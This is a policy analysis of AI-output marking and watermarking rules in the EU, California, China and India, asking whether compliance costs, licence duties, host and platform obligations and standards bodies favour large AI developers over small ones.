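The number of small signatories is weak evidence that marking is cheap. Signing takes only a form and an executive's signature, and the main costs come later. Most companies signed before the December deadline for older systems, and all of them signed before the interoperability deadline. Small firms may also have signed to avoid the gap analysis and extra requests for information that come with not signing.

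The list is also a poor sample of small AI developers. The provider section includes Lufthansa, the Barcelona Provincial Council and several recruitment and training businesses. Some of them probably build on other companies' models and use the marks those models add. Companies that sell marking or detection tools can also sign, and they have an interest in supporting the code. Small developers that left the EU or abandoned a product because of the rules wouldn't appear on the list.

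Data on how much the small signatories spent and how many met the code's requirements on time would be more informative. Withdrawals would also be useful evidence, since a company can withdraw by letter.

### Enforcement so far

National market surveillance authorities will do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. In the example above, the AI Office would supervise the large developer and a national authority the property firm.

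One authority might therefore accept the property firm's explanation for its unmarked text, while another might fine a similar firm for the same gap. Signing the code reduces the risk of uneven treatment because it gives the authorities a common set of measures to check.

The authorities' powers began on 2 August, but most of the chatbots and image generators people use were on the market before then and have had to comply only since 2 December. The Commission's pages on Article 50 and the code don't mention any investigation or fine for missing marks. National authorities may have started cases without announcing them, but they have had little time to decide any.

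Authorities can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, including a competitor. A large developer could report a start-up whose pictures lack a watermark, and a start-up would need only a few test files to report a large developer whose detector doesn't work.

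## How California, China and India divide the duties

California's marking law, the California AI Transparency Act, took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's. The legislature had passed it in 2024 as SB 942, and it initially exempted small developers by covering only generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. A second law, SB 1000, abolished that exemption after 59 days, on 30 September, with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's client alert.

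This removed a prominent example of a marking rule that applied only to large developers. A five-person company with a public image generator must now mark its pictures in California, as it must in the EU and China. India also has no size threshold for generators. The rules differ more in what they require of others, including publishers of model weights, sites that host them, app stores and social networks.

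### California before and after SB 1000

Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026) reports that State Senator Josh Becker, who co-wrote the original Act, called the coordination with European regulators over the start date unprecedented. But the two regimes' rules on size matched only after SB 1000, which also changed most of the Act's other duties.

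| | 2 August 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must mark output | Developers of systems with over a million monthly users | Developers of any publicly accessible system |
| Visible label | Developers must offer users the option | No duty |
| Hidden mark | Required | Required |
| Free checking tool | The developer's own | The developer's own or a third party's |
| Licensee who removes the marks | Loses the licence within 96 hours | Loses the licence or gets a notice within 72 hours |

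The Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it has little effect on most open-weight language models. The hidden mark must include a unique identifier and record the developer, the system and its version, the time of creation, and whether the system created or altered the content. Under the enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), the mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" and comply with or be compatible with widely recognised industry standards. These requirements apply only as far as technically feasible.

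The Act doesn't name a standard. The blog post *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, written in August about a late draft, argues that C2PA is the only real candidate. Even if that is right, the Act doesn't require a certificate from C2PA's trust list. A small developer could sign its own records, though it would probably also need a watermark because metadata is so easy to delete.

The main relief for small developers is that they can link to a third-party checking tool that recognises their marks instead of running their own. The tool must be free, accept uploads or links, and work from other software. Its operator can't demand more personal information than the law makes strictly necessary. Google's SynthID Detector might not qualify, because it requires an account and Google bans bulk checking by software. A site that reads Content Credentials could probably meet these conditions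 more easily.

California's fines are much harder on small firms than the EU's. Each violation carries a $5,000 fine, and each day counts as a new violation. A developer that left its pictures unmarked for 30 days would owe $150,000, which is 15% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $1 million and 0.0015% for one that takes in $10 billion. In the EU, a firm with €1 million in turnover would pay at most €30,000.

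Little suggests that legislators saw removing the threshold as a large change. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis for a June hearing, lists it among "various minor adjustments". In a statement in the same document, Becker explains why the marks should follow common standards and why visible labels can mislead, but not why small developers should lose their exemption.

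At that point SB 1000 had no registered opponents, and TechNet, a technology trade association, supported it on condition of amendments. TechNet had opposed AB 853, a 2025 law that extended the Act to platforms, model hosts and camera makers, calling its platform and hosting duties overly broad and unclear (TechNet, 2025). This pattern fits the theory that established companies mind marking rules less when small competitors also have to follow them. But it is weak evidence, because SB 1000 also gave large developers things they had good reason to want, such as the end of the visible-label option.

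### Ending a licence

The original Act tried to stop licensees from removing a model's marks. The 2024 text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), required developers to bind licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to add the hidden mark. A developer that learned a licensee had removed this ability had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee had to stop using the system.

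This is simple for a company that sells access to its model under a negotiated contract, but awkward for a developer that publishes weights under an open-source licence. Licences such as Apache 2.0 grant everyone a permanent right to use and change the work, so that people can build on it without fearing that the owner will withdraw permission.

In June 2026 GitHub joined Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla in asking the legislature to drop the revocation duty from SB 1000, which then gave developers 72 hours to terminate a licence. They argued that the duty was incompatible with widely used licences and would create uncertainty for anyone whose software depended on someone else's. They preferred the EU code's approach, under which a note in the documentation is enough. They also called revocation unnecessary, because people who modify and deploy AI systems already have their own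 duties.

Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, called this misdirection. Kühn wrote for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software, and made three arguments:

- No generative AI system in wide public use is free software anyway, so there is no conflict to resolve.
- Permissive licences such as MIT let a distributor add terms, so a developer could release a model under MIT with an extra term that meets the Act.
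- The GPL, a licence that requires modified versions to stay free, already ends when someone breaks its terms. It also provides that anyone who can't obey both the GPL and another legal obligation must stop distributing the work.

The first argument is too hasty. Black Forest Labs, for instance, has released an image model, FLUX.1 [schnell], under Apache 2.0. People disagree about whether a model with secret training data counts as open source, but the conflict comes from the rights the licence grants, which are the same either way.

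Kühn is right that a developer can add terms to a future release, but the developer can't add them to copies it has already licensed. A licence that forbids one particular modification is also arguably no longer open source. The GPL argument is similarly weak, because the GPL ends when someone breaks its terms, and removing a watermark is the kind of change those terms permit. If the fallback is that everybody stops distributing the model, developers who want to keep sharing it have good reason to worry.

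WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people document human rights abuses, found Kühn's analysis persuasive and asked the legislature to keep the termination duty. It argued that provenance is mostly lost after generation, and that once a licensee had altered a system, ending the licence was the only way to stop the system from operating unmarked. This argument was strong under the original Act, which put no marking duty on licensees with fewer than a million users, but it was weaker by August because SB 1000 would apply directly to any licensee who offered the altered system to the public.

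The legislature chose a compromise. A developer must tell licensees about their duties when it grants the licence. If the developer later learns that an identifiable licensee has altered the system so that it breaks the Act, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. A licensee who gets a notice then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports that it has neither fixed the system nor stopped using it, the developer must tell California's attorney general.

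This removes most of the conflict with open-source licences. A publisher of weights can choose the notice and leave the licence alone, so the requirement to stop comes from state law rather than the publisher. The Act also doesn't require anyone to monitor licensees. A developer who never hears about an altered copy, or can't identify who made it, has no duty to act.

Volunteers still carry some burden. A volunteer who learns on Friday evening that a named company has stripped the marks from the volunteer's model must send the notice by Monday evening. A large developer can give this job to its lawyers. A volunteer can avoid it most easily by not checking whether anyone has removed the marks, and the Act gives little reason to check.

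### Sites that host models

From 1 January 2027, a site that offers generative AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that doesn't add the marks the Act requires, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). This rule could hurt small open-weight developers more than any other provision, but it has attracted less attention. SB 1000 left it in place.

Understanding AI's *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* criticised a similar rule in an earlier bill, partly because it was unclear whether a model counted as a "system". The current definition of a hosting platform is fairly clear on this point, despite a missing word, because it covers sites that offer a system's "source code or model weights". California's rules therefore apply to model weights on their own, unlike the EU's.

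The definition has no size threshold, so it fits a university's mirror site or a developer's own download page as well as Hugging Face and GitHub. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* points out that the two laws combine to widen the range of models a host must consider. Under the old threshold, that range was limited to models from perhaps a dozen companies. Now the rule covers image, audio and video models from anyone, including a hobbyist who fine-tunes an image generator and uploads the result.

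A host's duty depends largely on the word "knowingly". A host with more than a million files can't test each one, and the Act doesn't require it to, but the host could learn about an unmarked model from a complaint or a published test. In the 2025 count of image generators, most of the Hugging Face models and apps didn't mark their output. If a similar study named the unmarked ones next year, Hugging Face would find it hard to deny knowing about them.

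California's law is also unclear about what an open-weight developer has to do to comply. Marks on open-weight models are easy to delete or train away, so they can't meet the requirement to be "extraordinarily difficult to remove". A generous reading of the exception for technical feasibility would only require the developer to ship the model with a working mark. A strict reading would bar anyone from publishing the weights of an image model in California. The blog post treats both readings as open. The generous one seems much more likely to prevail, because the strict one would make the exception almost meaningless for open models, but a host's lawyers may not want to rely on that.

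Hosts could respond by asking each uploader to declare that a model adds marks, which would take a small developer a few minutes plus the work of adding a free watermark. They could also block Californian users from unmarked models, or accept only models whose marks they recognise. The last option would be the worst for small developers, because the host would then control a list much like C2PA's.

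GitHub's June announcement concerned licences and didn't mention the hosting rule, so it doesn't indicate what GitHub will do. The penalty may not force a drastic choice, because the clause that makes each day a separate violation lists developers, large platforms and camera makers but not hosts. A host would owe $5,000 per violation, although a court might count each model as a separate violation.

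### Platforms and cameras in California

Unlike the AI Act, California's rules also require large platforms to read the marks. From January 2027, the duty applies to social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. AB 2713, a companion law to SB 1000, set out the current terms (CalMatters, 2026).

These platforms must look for provenance data in the content they distribute, show users whether it identifies the content as AI-made, and let them inspect it. To the extent technically feasible, they must also not knowingly remove it. This would help small developers, because metadata is the cheapest mark to add and platforms have usually discarded it.

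The duty covers only marks that comply with, or are compatible with, widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. A platform would have to read a start-up's C2PA record but could ignore a watermark that only Google's detector recognises, which takes away some of SynthID's advantage. But a platform also has to show this information reliably, and it might decide that only records from signers on C2PA's trust list are reliable enough. Neither law mentions a trust list, so the platform would make that choice.

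Camera makers must offer a hidden mark, switched on by default, in devices they first produce for sale in California from January 2028. This duty also has no size threshold, but makers must comply only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with adopted standards.

TechNet complained that the last round of amendments to the bill, on 5 September 2025, created new obligations and significant compliance burdens. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), a floor analysis of the bill, reports that the amendments narrowed it and removed several requirements on large platforms and camera makers. Both accounts can be true, since an amendment can drop some duties and reword others, but the large companies clearly won some concessions.

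### China

China puts much more of the work on distributors. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025. The measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. They apply to companies that provide AI services over the internet, regardless of how many users those companies have.

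A generator's operator may have to add two kinds of label. Explicit labels, which people can see or hear, are compulsory for services that could mislead the public, such as chatbots, voice cloning and face generation. Under the standard, the text of an image's label must be at least 5% of the height or width of the image, whichever is shorter, or about 51 pixels on a 1,024-pixel square. A user can ask for a file without the explicit label, but the operator must first explain the user's own labelling duties and keep a record for at least six months.

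Implicit labels go into the file's metadata and record that AI made the content, along with the operator's name or code and a reference number. The agencies encourage watermarks but don't require them. The operator also doesn't need a certificate from an outside authority, so a five-person company can add the metadata with a few lines of code. But the label is unsigned, so it is much weaker evidence than a Content Credential.

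Platforms that distribute content then have to check it, and they apply one of three labels:

1. If the metadata identifies the file as AI-made, the platform tells viewers that it is.
2. If the metadata doesn't, but the user declares that AI made the file, the platform labels it as possibly AI-made.
3. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of generation, it labels the file as suspected AI content.

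The last step reduces the advantage of leaving out the metadata, because a provider can't promise its customers unlabelled posts when the platform may label them anyway. The platform duty also has no size threshold, so a small forum has to do the same checks as the largest social networks, probably at a much higher cost per user.

App stores must also ask whether each app submitted to them generates content with AI and, if so, check the developer's labelling materials. Developers must include the same materials when they register an algorithm with the authorities or undergo a security assessment. A small developer therefore can't rely on going unnoticed. Some Chinese app stores belong to companies that build AI models, including Huawei and Tencent, so a start-up may have to submit its materials to a competitor. Apple has a similar position in code signing. This overlap alone doesn't show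 that any store has treated a rival unfairly.

China's labelling measures neither exempt open-source models nor set specific rules for them. Their scope depends partly on the country's 2023 rules for generative AI, which exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering a service to the public in mainland China. A company that only publishes weights therefore seems to have no labelling duty, while one that runs them as a public chatbot does. DeepSeek and Alibaba do both, so they have to label their own services' output.

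The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously remove or forge labels, or to supply tools for doing so, which is a further risk for publishers of altered models. A program built to strip labels would presumably break this rule, but an image model that never added them probably wouldn't, although much depends on how officials interpret "maliciously".

### India

India regulates synthetic content through its rules for online intermediaries, businesses that store, transmit or otherwise handle other people's information. The government published amendments to these rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. That was very little time for start-ups and their larger competitors alike to change their products.

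The amendments cover audio, images and video that show a person or event realistically enough that people could mistake it for the real thing. They don't cover text alone or routine edits such as colour correction and compression. A cartoon of a flooded street would probably need no mark, but a realistic picture of one might.

An intermediary that offers a tool for making such content must label the output prominently. To the extent technically feasible, it must also embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, with a unique identifier that points to the tool. It may not let users remove the label or the provenance mechanism. The government dropped an earlier draft's requirement that visible labels cover at least 10% of the picture. These duties apply to businesses of any size.

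India requires social networks with more than five million registered users in the country to ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answers, and label the content they confirm is synthetic. Smaller networks don't have to do this.

An intermediary that fails to meet these duties can lose its safe harbour, which normally shields it from liability for what its users post. This threatens a large social network more than a small image generator, because the network carries far more content that somebody might sue over.

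The amendments don't mention open weights. Someone who publishes a model for others to run on their own computers handles no information on their behalf, and so may not be an intermediary. A site that hosts the model is one, at least for the files it stores. Indian law also defines a "computer resource" broadly enough to include software, so an official could argue that the site offers a tool for making synthetic content. The site would then have to prevent users from removing the labels, which no host can do once people have downloaded the model. The rules were evidently written for hosted apps, and enforcement against a model host seems unlikely, but the text doesn't exclude it.

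### Where the burden falls

The table compares the four regimes, including duties that begin in California in January 2027.

| Regime | Size threshold for generators | Open weights | Detector duty | Platform duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | None | No marking duty for weights alone | Providers must make output detectable; the code requires free detectors, with limits for text | None in the marking rule |
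| California | None since September 2026 | Covered; hosts may not knowingly offer unmarked systems | Developers, who may use a third party's tool | Over 2 million monthly users: read, show and keep standard marks |
| China | None | No special rule; duties fall on public services | None for generators | All content platforms check and label; app stores check apps |
| India | None | No special rule; position of hosts unclear | None for generators | Over 5 million registered users: ask, check and label |

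Platform duties fall most clearly on incumbents when they have a size threshold, as in California and India. Google, Meta and ByteDance have to pay for reading marks, and a start-up's marks become more useful without extra work by the start-up. California's version helps entrants more than India's because it protects standard metadata no matter which developer added it. China's version costs large platforms the most in total, but it also applies to small ones.

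California's flat fines do the opposite, since a penalty that could close a start-up would barely affect Google. Checks by hosts and app stores can also disadvantage entrants. An established developer can reach customers through its own website and products, while a newcomer often depends on Hugging Face or an app store, so a delay or mistaken refusal harms the newcomer much more.

The treatment of model weights is harder to classify. The EU and China exempt those who publish weights and put the duty on those who build a public service. That protects volunteers, but it also lets Google, Meta and Alibaba publish models that don't mark their output and leave small app makers to add the marks. California puts the duty on the original developer as well, so a small company that builds on a large developer's open model should more often receive one that already marks its output. But a hobbyist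 who uploads a fine-tuned image model then has the same duty as Google and faces the same $5,000 daily fine.

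## Costs, incentives and the evidence on competition

A marking rule may cost Google far more in total than it costs a five-person company and still leave Google better off. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm whose costs rise usually charges more or sells less, which lets its competitors charge more too. A large firm can therefore gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more per unit sold. The large firm doesn't have to bankrupt anyone, or sell at a loss first as it would in a price war.

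In 1968, Oliver Williamson described how large mechanised coal mines in the United States could benefit from a high industry-wide wage, because smaller mines used more labour for each ton of coal.

### A fixed cost divided by users

The hypothetical marking cost of €200,000 a year comes to €0.20 a user for a developer with a million users and €20 a user for one with ten thousand. If each user pays €60 a year, the smaller developer spends a third of its revenue on marking.

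The large developer gains if the rule lets it raise its price by more than €0.20 without losing customers. A €1 increase would bring in an extra €1 million against the €200,000 it spends, while a €0.05 increase would leave it with a €150,000 loss.

A large gain of this kind seems unlikely in AI. OpenAI probably sets its prices with Google and Anthropic in mind, and their marking costs per user are also tiny. A fixed cost doesn't change what a small developer pays to serve one more customer, so the developer may keep its price the same and absorb the loss for as long as it can. The damage would come later, when small firms closed or never opened. A founder who expects to earn €150,000 a year before marking costs has no reason to launch if marking costs €200,000.

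The €200,000 figure is invented because no developer seems to have published what it spends on marking. In a study of marks for images and video, the European Commission (2026) names implementation cost as one of the critical trade-offs, but this doesn't show how large the cost is. More is known about where the costs arise. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic says its text watermark needs no extra tokens and so doesn't make Claude more expensive to run. Most of the expense is therefore probably in the systems around the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues list secure key storage, detection thresholds and access control for any developer that keeps its detector private. Phan and colleagues add that a developer that changes its keys or upgrades its model must keep the old keys and settings to check older text. These costs depend little on the number of users,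 as the theory requires.

Free tools lower the cost of compliance. If a small developer used a free watermark and free signing software, and spent 20 days of staff time a year on them at €500 a day, the staff time would cost €10,000 a year.

| Hypothetical annual cost | Per user, one million users | Per user, ten thousand users |
|---|---|---|
| €200,000, everything built in-house | €0.20 | €20 |
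| €10,000, free tools and 20 days of work | €0.01 | €1 |

The small developer still pays a hundred times as much per user, but the difference has fallen from €19.80 to €0.99. Marking costs it less than 2% of its revenue, and the founder who expected to earn €150,000 launches after all.

For images, the second row is probably closer to the truth, even with certificate fees after the free first year. Marking text is harder for a small firm that rents a model whose developer doesn't mark the output. The firm would have to alter the finished text, which Phan and colleagues note can require a second model or another outside service. It would then pay to mark every text it produces, while the model's developer could have added the mark almost for free.

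### What the EU's data protection law did to concentration

The best-measured comparison is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which web technology vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after enforcement began. These vendors supply websites with advertising, analytics and similar services.

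A week after the deadline, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so concentration rose by 17%. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with an index that adds the squares of the vendors' market shares. For example, four equal vendors score 0.25. If one grows to 40% while the others shrink to 20% each, the score rises by 12%, to 0.28. Most of the 17% increase came from vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

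The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, about seven months later, but it lasted longer among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. If entrenchment is defined as a lasting advantage, the overall effect would not count, but the effect among advertising vendors might.

Christian Peukert, Stefan Bechtold and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), which follows more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR to six months after it. Every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. Websites outside the law's scope also used fewer vendors, which makes it harder to find an unaffected comparison group.

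Small suppliers may have suffered more in the market for phone apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Concentration indexes don't count apps that never launch, so this loss of apps is closer to the harm that a fixed marking cost might do.

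These results apply only partly to marking rules. The GDPR limited the use of personal data, which advertising vendors needed for their main product, whereas an image generator works just as well with a watermark as without one. A developer can also add a watermark in an afternoon with a free software library, but no such library could make an app that relies on personal data comply with the GDPR. These differences suggest that marking rules should do less damage than the GDPR did.

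One mechanism does carry over to the AI Act. Websites were responsible for the vendors they used, and a well-known vendor may have looked safer. Similarly, a small firm that builds on another company's model remains liable if the model supplier's mark fails. It may choose OpenAI over an unknown supplier for that reason alone, even if the unknown supplier's marks work well. This would help large model developers even if compliance cost small developers nothing, so free marking tools wouldn't prevent it.

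### When marking costs customers

All of this assumes that marking affects only what a developer spends on compliance. If customers dislike marks, a developer that adds them can lose far more than that. If 1% of the large developer's million users, who each pay €60 a year, leave for an unmarked rival, it loses €600,000 a year, three times the hypothetical cost of marking. If all 10,000 went to the small developer, the small developer would double in size.

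OpenAI took seriously the risk of losing users to rivals that don't watermark. In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had a working text watermark and had been debating for about two years whether to release it. In an April 2023 survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% told OpenAI they would use the chatbot less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. In a separate survey the same month, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one.

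What people tell a survey is weak evidence of what they will do. Anthropic provided a better test in August 2026, when it began marking text from new Claude models worldwide. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) described it as the only large developer then marking text to comply with the EU rules, so unhappy customers had somewhere to go. They gave several reasons for being unhappy:

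- Some users expected clients or teachers to reject work that carried a mark, even if Claude had only edited or translated it.
- Users outside Europe asked why an EU law should affect them.
- Some critics objected to any loss of quality. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) called it unacceptable for a tool to give up "an iota of clarity" to show where text came from.

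Kalina Bontcheva and Dino Pedreschi, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code, rejected the complaint that watermarks make writing worse. Uuk reports that Bontcheva thinks only very short texts suffer. But customers who believe the complaint may leave even if it is false.

Users were clearly angry, but it is much less clear how many left. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) summarises reporting by Business Insider, which found dozens of posts from people saying they had cancelled and interviewed four of them. Anthropic told Business Insider that cancellations hadn't increased since the announcement. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but dozens of cancellations would also be too few to notice at a company that size.

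Other grievances make the posts harder to interpret. Users had been complaining since the spring that Claude was getting worse, as *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported in April. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* reports that some of those cancelling in August also cited an unrelated newspaper article. One of Business Insider's four interviewees had cancelled in July, before the watermark existed, because of declining quality and limited access to the best models.

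Komersant's *Paying users are abandoning Anthropic Claude due to the appearance of “watermarks”* describes where two customers went. One moved to the coding tool Cursor and to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company. The other, who feared contractual penalties if a client found a mark in delivered code, chose Chinese providers. Neither moved to a very small start-up. If users who dislike marks mostly move from one large developer to another, marking hurts the first company to adopt it but does little to help small competitors.

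Many European businesses have been moving to Chinese open-weight models. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), attributes the move to cost and reliable access. The companies Lindy and Floxy cut their costs by about 95% and 92% when they switched to DeepSeek's models. American export controls had also taken one of Anthropic's models offline for a short time in June 2026, and companies could run a downloaded model without fear of another cut-off. Savings that large would persuade a business to switch even without marking rules, so the move does not show that businesses are avoiding marking.

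OpenAI found a way to comply while leaving most of its text unmarked. In October 2026 it introduced a watermark called textGrain for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, and API customers anywhere can opt in, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says the introduction is gradual because the technology is early and has limits. That may be the real reason, but the policy also means that an American customer who left Claude to avoid a watermark could switch to ChatGPT.

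Anthropic, by contrast, marks text globally because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit marking by region, according to The Next Web. A small developer may have the same difficulty. If marks drive customers away, a company that can limit marking to Europe has an advantage over one that can't.

The risk of losing customers will probably shrink as more developers comply. Since 2 December the EU's duty has also applied to older systems, so a European who wants unmarked text can no longer lawfully get it from another large provider. As Monash Lens notes, services outside the EU's reach and open-weight models on people's own computers will presumably remain available. Using those takes more effort than switching subscriptions, and I expect most people who only mildly dislike watermarks not to bother.

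### Who asked lawmakers for what

Large developers have mostly accepted marking in principle and argued about the details. OpenAI contributed to drafting the EU's code and supports it. It has also asked for European AI rules in general to be flexible, proportionate and based on risk. Google announced on 24 July 2026 that it would sign the code and criticised it in the same statement. Massin, who runs Google's government affairs work with the EU, warned that more regulatory complexity could work against Europe's goals for competitiveness and simplification. Massin also argued that flooding content with "overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures" might give people less clarity.

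Large companies' positions on California's bills have depended on the terms. TechCrunch reported in August 2024 that OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft supported AB 3211, a marking bill that never became law. A trade group representing Adobe and Microsoft had called the bill unworkable that April, before legislators amended it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, industry representatives argued at the 2025 hearings on AB 853 that provenance data can disappear for harmless technical reasons such as compression. TechNet opposed AB 853 and then gave conditional support to SB 1000, which ended the exemption for small developers.

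GitHub and other companies on the open-source side made a narrower request, that California end the duty to revoke licences. Microsoft owns GitHub and sits on C2PA's steering committee, so an incumbent was lobbying through a subsidiary to ease the rules for open-weight developers.

Civil society groups haven't consistently sided with small developers either. WITNESS and the Software Freedom Conservancy both defended the revocation duty. In the wider argument over delayed AI launches in Europe, the consumer group BEUC and the privacy group noyb answered that developers should make products that protect people's safety and privacy, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Some of the strongest early opposition to the marking duty came from a think tank, the Center for Data Innovation. In its article *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep*, Lisinska and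 Castro (2024) argued that watermarking might not be feasible or effective for some kinds of media.

Very small commercial developers, who stand to lose the most from a fixed cost, are largely missing from this record. A five-person company rarely has staff to write to a legislature. The absence of these developers could mean that marking is cheap for them or that they didn't know the rules were coming.

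A large company may have ordinary reasons to support a rule, so its support doesn't prove that it wants to exclude rivals. Nemecek and colleagues note that a developer that marks its output alone risks losing users to competitors that don't. A rule that binds everyone removes that risk, so OpenAI could favour one solely to avoid losing users to Google and Anthropic. A company may also want a single standard instead of several, want good publicity, or think that marking is right. It can dislike the paperwork and still welcome a rule that spreads its watermark, which would fit Google's July statement well.

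A letter in which a large developer asked to end the small-developer exemption, or internal documents showing that it welcomed the burden on start-ups, would be better evidence of a motive to exclude than TechNet's support for a bill with many provisions. Motive matters less here than effect, because a rule can entrench incumbents that never asked for it.

### What the market data show so far

The most careful count of AI products withheld from Europe is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which ends just before the marking duty began. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest EU rate, at about 26%.

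Of the 68 delays and non-releases across both markets, GovAI's researchers tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the most common obstacle, especially when a company had trained a model on personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, and none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in the first five months of 2026.

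Companies' explanations for delaying launches need some caution. According to CEPA, many European policymakers suspect that American companies delay launches to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. GovAI's researchers had to judge the reasons from public sources, so they couldn't entirely settle this. Their data also cover Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic but not small developers, so they would not show whether start-ups had been avoiding the EU in large numbers.

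Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small tech companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, while 60% had not. The main reasons for the changes were data handling and safety checks. The survey shows that regulation can change what small firms sell, but it predates the marking duty and does not show whether watermarks have the same effect.

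In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. The release has drawn attention to the AI Act's treatment of open models. Constantin (2026) observes in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that the Act's open-source exemption rewards this split. The exemption doesn't cover the marking duty, though that duty doesn't apply to weights alone anyway. Meta also had commercial reasons to keep its best model closed, so the release is poor evidence that marking rules shaped its strategy.

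There are no published figures yet on how many small developers have closed, left the EU or lost market share since August. Most existing systems have had to comply only since 2 December, and the GDPR studies needed months of data from before and after that law's deadline. An early fall in the number of small developers would also be hard to attribute to the marking rules, because prices and models are changing so fast.

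OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text in the EU but not in most other places, so a researcher with subscription data could check whether European users left at a higher rate than users elsewhere after October. Anthropic's watermark applies worldwide, which rules out a similar comparison between regions. For images, the EU and California duties began on the same day, so American users would be a poor control group.

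### When a standards body excludes a competitor

If C2PA or a group of watermark owners did shut out small developers, competition law might offer a remedy. American courts treat lobbying a government differently from controlling a private standard. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railways hadn't broken antitrust law by campaigning for legislation that would hurt lorry companies. Google therefore wouldn't break antitrust law by lobbying California for a rule that harms start-ups, even if it intended that harm.

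The protection is weaker inside a standards body. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit feared that a private fire safety code would approve a plastic alternative. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal to approve it, which failed 394 to 390. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, although many governments copied the code into law. If several AI developers voted for a needless C2PA requirement to keep out a rival, they couldn't rely on the *Noerr* defence just because legislators pay attention to C2PA.

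*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) is closer still to the conformance programme. A manufacturer complained that a gas industry association that included its competitors had denied its burner a seal of approval without objective tests, and that utilities wouldn't supply gas for unapproved burners. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed. The refusal of gas mattered as much as the missing seal. A developer that C2PA rejected would have a much stronger case if platforms also refused its unsigned pictures, but so far they don't.

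American courts usually weigh an exclusion's harm to competition against the standard's benefits, rather than treating the exclusion as automatically illegal. C2PA could defend a demanding security test by pointing to incidents like Nikon's.

In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard will normally comply with Article 101 if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and access to it is fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory. C2PA's specification is free, which helps it meet the access condition, but its invitation-only steering committee and confidential applications fit the participation and transparency conditions less well. If a standard misses one of these conditions, the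 Commission would look at its actual effects rather than treat it as automatically illegal.

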